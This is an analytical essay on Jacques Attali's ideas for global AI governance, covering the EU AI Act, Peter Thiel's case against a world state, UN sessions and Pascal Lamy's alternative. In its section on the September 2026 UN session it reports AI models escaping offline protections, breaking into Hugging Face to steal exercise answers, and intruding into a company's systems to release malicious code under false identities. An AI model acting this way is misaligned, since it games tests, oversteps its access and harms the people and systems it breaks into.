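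He gives the Act too much credit in places. He calls the EU the first political entity to define the conditions under which AI is acceptable, but China had binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for public generative AI services in 2023. The European Commission's *Entrée en vigueur du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) more cautiously calls the Act the world's first comprehensive AI regulation. The ban on surveillance also has exceptions, such as allowing police to use live facial recognition in public places to look for missing people or prevent a terrorist attack. The Act's right to an explanation covers only certain high-risk uses, and a company can explain the main reasons for a decision without being able to say exactly how its model reached it.

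Attali compares Europe with the United States and China in *Taking the Battle for Human Attention Seriously* (Social Europe, 2026). He describes attention as a limited biological resource. A fast system in the brain reacts to novelty and fear, while a slower one handles reasoning, and social media companies make money by triggering the fast one. He argues that generative AI makes this worse because it can cheaply produce messages tailored to each person's psychological profile. In his account, the United States relies on private platforms that dominate the world, while China tightly controls attention at home and projects influence abroad through TikTok. Europe has no major platforms and mostly regulates foreign ones.

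Attali does not expect regulation to be enough. In the middle of his three possible futures, regulation imposes "partial constraints" and stabilises the system, but companies keep the same incentives. In the best, societies manage attention deliberately, and AI protects it instead of capturing it. He calls for governing attention as a "strategic asset" but does not say who would govern it. This is a serious omission because a government that manages what people pay attention to can also distract them from its own failures. By his own description, China already does something like this. A narrower policy, such as a ban on certain addictive designs, would carry less of that risk.

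The essay is about attention, so it says little about how Washington or Beijing regulates AI more generally. Attali mentions the American jury that held Meta and YouTube liable for addicting young users, which shows that American courts can restrain platforms too. In *Seven threats on which everything depends*, he calls for a global competition policy. That fits badly with his essay on Europe's choice, where he attacks the EU's "absurd competition rules" for blocking mergers and complains that Europe has a hundred telecom operators where the United States has four. He seems to want European companies to become giants before a world authority restrains all giants, and other countries might suspect that the restraint would never come.

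Attali's view of French AI policy is unclear. He told Ceccarelli that if he had advice for Macron he would give it in private. He did say that France had only itself to blame if Germany and Italy left it out of their plans, since Macron had about a year left in office and a very weak government. Any comment by Attali on the AI summit that Macron hosted in February 2025 is hard to find. Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, writes that Europe's position as an also-ran was painfully apparent there. It is also unclear what Attali thought of France's conduct in the negotiations over the Act. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *L’Intelligence artificielle*, writes that France's defence of innovation was a way to protect the growth of its own industry. Macron's priority has not changed much. In Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans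 l’IA* (2026), from 3 December, he urges Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China.

### What the AI Act can enforce

The Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and imposes few or none on most others. Barichella (2025), in a policy paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, counts this risk-based approach among the Act's strengths, along with a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology. He warns that lobbying and the speed of change in the industry still make regulation difficult.

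All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some relief for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

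This is much closer to enforceable law than anything in Attali's global AI charter. It provides for an inspector and a penalty, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. If the AI agent in the Australian example had broken into a French health portal while running on one of the most powerful models on the European market, its developer would probably have had to tell the Commission. The Act's voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, not three months.

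The arrangement also gives Attali a partial answer to Delmas-Marty, who wanted national communities to hold companies to account. For general-purpose models, EU members gave that job to the Commission, a body above them, evidently because they thought 27 separate regulators would not be enough.

### Where its reach ends

The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, wherever they make them. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, stresses that the Act therefore covers organisations along the whole global supply chain, and asks whether it could become a world standard. Attali is hopeful that it could, since he thinks EU rules often become global standards in practice. This could happen with safety testing, because companies usually sell the same model everywhere, so proper testing for Europe also covers users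 elsewhere. But a company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, and people elsewhere then get it without the European rules.

A model that never reaches the market is harder to regulate. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, so a company whose agent escaped from an internal test could argue that the Act did not apply. If the agent did damage in Europe, authorities would have to rely on other laws, such as those on hacking. The Act also exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes, so it does not cover the drones in Attali's 2026 editorial or most of what a European DARPA would fund.

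Other regions are writing their own rules. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports fears of a patchwork of competing and even contradictory standards, which would hinder universal regulation of a universal technology. Attali's minilateralism would accept a patchwork as a start, but a planetary rule of law would require compatible standards. If Europe demands a safety test that China doesn't recognise, a company can satisfy both regulators without the two agreeing on what is safe.

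Even inside Europe, the Commission may find it hard to use its strongest power, which is to cut off an American model. The threat is real because the developer would lose a market of over 440 million people. But European hospitals and companies would also lose a model they had come to rely on, and Washington might retaliate by restricting other services. This is the best argument for building as well as regulating, and Attali makes both halves of it without quite connecting them. Europe needs a model good enough for its hospitals to switch to during a dispute between the Commission and the American company, even if it isn't the world's best.

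## Would world-level control of AI be feasible, and would it be safe?

European law can't regulate military drones or AI models that stay off the European market. An authority that could regulate both would need power over the US and Chinese governments. Some critics think such an authority would end in tyranny, and others think states will never agree to it.

### Thiel's case against a world state

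Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has made the best-known argument about tyranny, and he puts it in religious terms. In an interview recorded for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he discussed two early twentieth-century stories, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist, the deceiver of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. Thiel objects that neither writer explains why people submit.

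Thiel's own explanation is that people have been able to imagine weapons that might destroy everything since 1945, which they couldn't in 1900, so a would-be world ruler could take power through fear, by talking about Armageddon all the time and offering "peace and safety". His modern example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that surviving some future technologies might require effective global governance and very effective policing. For AI, Thiel says, this would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous system.

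Thiel compares a world state to an East Germany that nobody could escape, and expects high taxes because people couldn't move elsewhere to avoid them. He doesn't think leaving most decisions to local authorities would help, because the world government would still decide anything as important as nuclear weapons. People could also give up their freedom to a world state and the AI could still go out of control.

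Thiel accepts that new technologies are dangerous, but he thinks it is more dangerous to stop developing them, because people in a society without growth fight over what there is. In 2024 he still accepted treaties, at least on trade, as long as the negotiators were sceptics who would hold out for good terms. He has since become harsher. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay that Thiel and Sam Wolfe published that July in the religious magazine *First Things*. In Thiel's account, climate activists and AI safety researchers are the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires", who build the treaties, shared regulations and AI moratoriums that a future ruler would need.

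One step in the argument is weak. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should worry far more about a world state than about Armageddon, because no one worries about a world state. Neglect is a good reason to examine a risk, but it doesn't make the risk bigger. This risk is also no longer neglected, since the American president now warns the United Nations about it.

### The visit to Paris and Attali's reply

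In January 2026 Thiel presented his argument at the Institut de France, which houses the French academies. *Peter Thiel comes to Paris to speak about the Antichrist*, a press report reposted on a forum, describes the visit as kept secret until the last moment. He spoke to a working group on the future of democracy at the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. The group's 25 previous guests were all French, and most were legal scholars, political scientists or historians.

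Attali replied in an editorial on his website that Thiel treats any attempt at global governance as the work of the Antichrist, a power that promises salvation in exchange for submission. He calls this a religious veneer on two ordinary fights, between regulation and innovation and between the state and the technologists. He argues that Silicon Valley's leaders control money and information but can't say what either is for, so they invoke the end of time to justify their power.

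The accusation about Thiel's motives is plausible. Lichtenberg makes it too, pointing out that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate his companies. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Smiley (2026) turns the Antichrist charge on Thiel, noting that he has the technology to help a state watch its citizens. But Thiel's warning could be correct even if his motives are selfish.

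Attali also accuses Thiel of caricaturing theology. He says that in Christian thought the Antichrist imitates the good and promises order, peace and security while destroying freedom, but Thiel told the Hoover Institution almost exactly the same thing. Attali has a better case when he cites the Jewish view that evil is always temporary and provokes a healthy reaction, since the inescapable state Thiel describes leaves little room for such a reaction.

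Attali then concedes that the arguments from Silicon Valley have some merit. Democracy and the market are only makeshift institutions, he writes, and can't supply an ideal. He wants Europe to defend social rights, human rights and fundamental freedoms, and to add a taste for risk and "a refusal of fear". The refusal of fear is an odd recommendation from him, because he has long expected fear to bring about world institutions. Thiel is warning about that outcome, and Attali doesn't address it. He doesn't defend world government in the editorial or explain what would keep one from abusing its power.

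### Does control have to be total?

Thiel is right that a world government would leave people nowhere to flee and no foreign power to overthrow it. People who fled East Germany had somewhere to go, and foreign armies ended Hitler's rule. But Thiel values the freedom to leave, and Attali complains that companies and criminals use that same freedom. A world authority could restrict their use of it without trapping everyone else. If its only job were to test powerful AI models, a company couldn't avoid the tests by moving, but countries would still set their own taxes and a dissident could still emigrate.

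At present, inspectors could inspect the large data centres where developers train the most powerful models, without monitoring every keystroke on everyone's laptop. These data centres are hard to hide because their thousands of specialised chips use so much electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly tracks uranium and plutonium rather than monitoring every physicist. Inspecting data centres may not remain sufficient, because training methods improve and anyone with enough hardware can modify a model once its developer publishes it. Inspectors who wanted to prevent every dangerous use would then have to monitor more and more people.

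How much surveillance is needed therefore depends on how many violations the world can survive. If an illegal model is like an illegal chemical plant, inspectors can miss a few and punish the owners later. If a single illegal model could kill everybody, inspectors can't miss any, and the state that Thiel describes becomes hard to avoid. Attali's 2023 warning about AIs joining forces against humans puts him nearer to the second view, so he especially needs to say what the limits would be.

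He hasn't said much about them. Attali hopes that hyperdemocracy, the democratic world order he forecast in 2006, would keep the market in check, but it's unclear who would restrain hyperdemocracy itself. His ten proposals from 2011 include a merged Security Council, which would consist of governments, some of them unelected, and an Estates General, which would collect citizens' opinions but couldn't vote anyone out. Attali thinks only democratic states last, but even if he is right, a world tyranny could do a lot of harm before it fell, and there would be no other country to help bring it down.

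Elections would help less than they do within a democracy. Together, India and China have about a third of the world's people, and nobody in China can campaign freely against the Communist Party. A world parliament would have to either seat members a dictatorship had effectively chosen or leave out a large part of humanity.

Narrower limits look more practical. A treaty could list the authority's powers, give inspection and judgment to separate bodies, expire unless members renewed it, and let countries leave. But a country could then leave in order to do what the treaty forbids. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

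Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, argues against Thiel that governments carry out agreements like the Paris climate accord through national parliaments and courts, and that voters can remove those governments. This is a good defence of treaties between democracies, but it gives much less support to Attali, who wants a law that binds governments even against their will and who in 2017 wanted an international police force to enforce it.

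### The secret world government

Thiel criticises something that people like Attali openly propose. Conspiracy theorists go further and treat Attali as an agent of a world government that already exists in secret. That is unlikely, since he has argued for the idea in interviews, put it in the title of a book and complained for decades that those in power won't listen. Attali is also Jewish, and the myth of a secret Jewish world government is much older than he is. It spread through *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903.

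Some of what these theorists quote is real, such as his 2009 column on swine flu and world government, and a reader can reasonably find it alarming. The slaughterhouse passage that Lead Stories checked is fake.

Such inventions are easier to believe because Attali has said bleak things about a related subject. In *L'Avenir de la vie*, a 1981 book of interviews by the journalist Michel Salomon, he predicted that euthanasia would become an essential instrument of future societies, and said that people past 60 or 65 cost society a lot. It's fair to criticise him for that interview, but he was forecasting, and he didn't propose to spread a virus or trick anyone into taking a deadly treatment.

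### Ten years of proposals

People who believe in a secret world government greatly overestimate how well governments cooperate. Puliafito (2026), in *Tutti i rinvii di un governo globale delle ia*, traces a decade of attempts to agree on AI. In April 2016 Japan proposed that the G7, a group of rich democracies, discuss shared principles for AI research. In 2018 France and Canada asked for an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. The United States and China both accepted non-binding G20 principles in 2019. But China stayed out of a new partnership on AI in 2020, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO when it adopted its recommendation on AI in 2021. Puliafito admires the UNESCO text but thinks that making it voluntary left it with no force.

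The UN then took up the subject. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that at a series of meetings in late September 2025, officials and company representatives told the Security Council and the General Assembly that AI needed more international scrutiny. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, found the Security Council's debate somewhat ironic, because the Council's permanent membership dates from 1945 and many UN procedures from the era of telegrams. On 6 July 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Boursorama's *Le chef de l'ONU appelle à une gouvernance mondiale "pensée et organisée"* (2026), he urged countries not to improvise humanity's future. The UN now also has an independent scientific panel on AI, about eight years after France and Canada asked for something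 similar.

### New York, September 2026

Three days after Guterres's speech, a cyberattack by AI models gave the UN a more urgent reason to meet. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve. In other incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every case.

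France held the Security Council presidency in September and called a session for the 23rd, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Council for the first time. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. It adds that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they called for a slower pace.

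Neither man asked for a world government. Their requests are more modest than Attali's planetary rule of law but more specific than his charter, which did not require incident reporting.

The American government refused even this. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming and said he wouldn't "stifle growth". At the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

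China was less direct. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against cliques and "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models. Before the Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them. Since both can veto the Council's decisions, the Council couldn't do what Altman and Amodei asked.

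Barrot calls the session the first stage of an "irreversible" effort at international regulation, which he says will take time. He organised the session, so some optimism is natural, but governments have often dropped such efforts. As a next step, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to use the leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. But Attali complained in 2011 that the G20 can't decide anything, and it will still include the United States and China.

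### Why their interests diverge

*Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (De Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025), a study for the French institute Ifri published before these events, helps to explain the positions in New York. It describes a race between three "blocs", the United States, China and Europe, in which rules are a competitive tool like data or computing power. So many bodies now discuss AI standards that no country has the resources to take part in all of them. Governments practise "forum shopping", picking the body whose rules suit them and constrain their competitors.

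The countries in New York behaved much as this predicts. Trump boasted that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and the leader has the most to lose from limits. China publishes many of its best models, so it gains if other countries adopt open ones. European governments have few leading AI companies to protect and can influence foreign ones mainly through law. All of these governments may still be sincere, and the Europeans may well be right about the danger. But each government's principles favour its own industry, and the others can see that.

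De Roucy-Rochegonde also describes a divide between rich and poor countries. Poor countries supply minerals and low-paid workers who help train AI, while most of the profits go elsewhere. They are also more exposed to job losses and have weaker welfare systems. A global charter would need these countries' signatures, but one that only prevented catastrophes would do little about these problems.

Despite fragmentation, competing governments have accepted some narrow or regional commitments on AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and that the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it. In November of that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

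### Lamy's alternative

Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, shares Attali's view of the danger but proposes a different remedy. In LCP's *L'intelligence artificielle, c'est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire* (29 October 2026), he compares AI to the nuclear bomb and says that someone will have to verify that its risks are contained. That requires international agreements, which don't yet exist at the global level. He sees no real reason for the United States and China to cooperate as rivals, so he would start "from below". Security experts would meet to discuss incidents, procedures and transparency, agree on what counts as a serious incident, and set up a platform for sharing reports of such incidents. States, companies, NGOs and scientific institutions could join without waiting for a political deal.

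Lamy doesn't say which nuclear agreement he would copy, but none of them needed a world government. Attali counts nuclear weapons as a failure of regulation and draws the opposite lesson. Lamy's argument is stronger. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Treaties helped, and American and Soviet protection also persuaded allies to do without bombs. The two superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their bitter rivalry because each wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Washington and Beijing could have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, so Lamy is too pessimistic about them.

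AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. Uranium is difficult to enrich and nuclear tests cause detectable tremors, but a thief can copy an AI model onto a few drives. Governments negotiating nuclear treaties also never had to ask private companies to give up a product with so many paying customers.

Lamy's platform is close to what Altman asked for, and to the minilateralism that Attali recommended in 2011. Companies have reasons to use it, because they can learn from each other's accidents. But they also have reasons to keep their worst accidents quiet, and a voluntary platform can't make them report. The enforcement Attali demands would help here, although a national regulator with the right to inspect companies could provide much of it.

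### Has Attali's prediction come true?

In 2023, Attali wrote of his charter, "Naturally, we will not do this." So far he is right, since there is no binding worldwide text on AI and the two countries that matter most have declined to support one. But the previous decade of voluntary principles suggests that this was a safe prediction, and his exception for a planetary rule of law makes it hard to refute. A prediction that states would do nothing at all would have been wrong, given the European law and convention.

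Attali's claim that crises lead to new institutions gets less support. The Council met with the heads of the companies involved about ten weeks after the July break-in, which is quick by UN standards, but no new inspector, court or duty resulted. Attali could fairly reply that the theft of answers to a test is not the major crisis he had in mind.

A bigger crisis might not help either, because people may fear different things. Jean Monnet, Attali's role model, worked with countries that had just fought each other and feared another war. In Washington, the fear of losing to China competes with the fear of AI itself and leads to the opposite policy. If an American AI model caused a disaster, some governments would probably demand common rules, while others would conclude that they needed a stronger model of their own.
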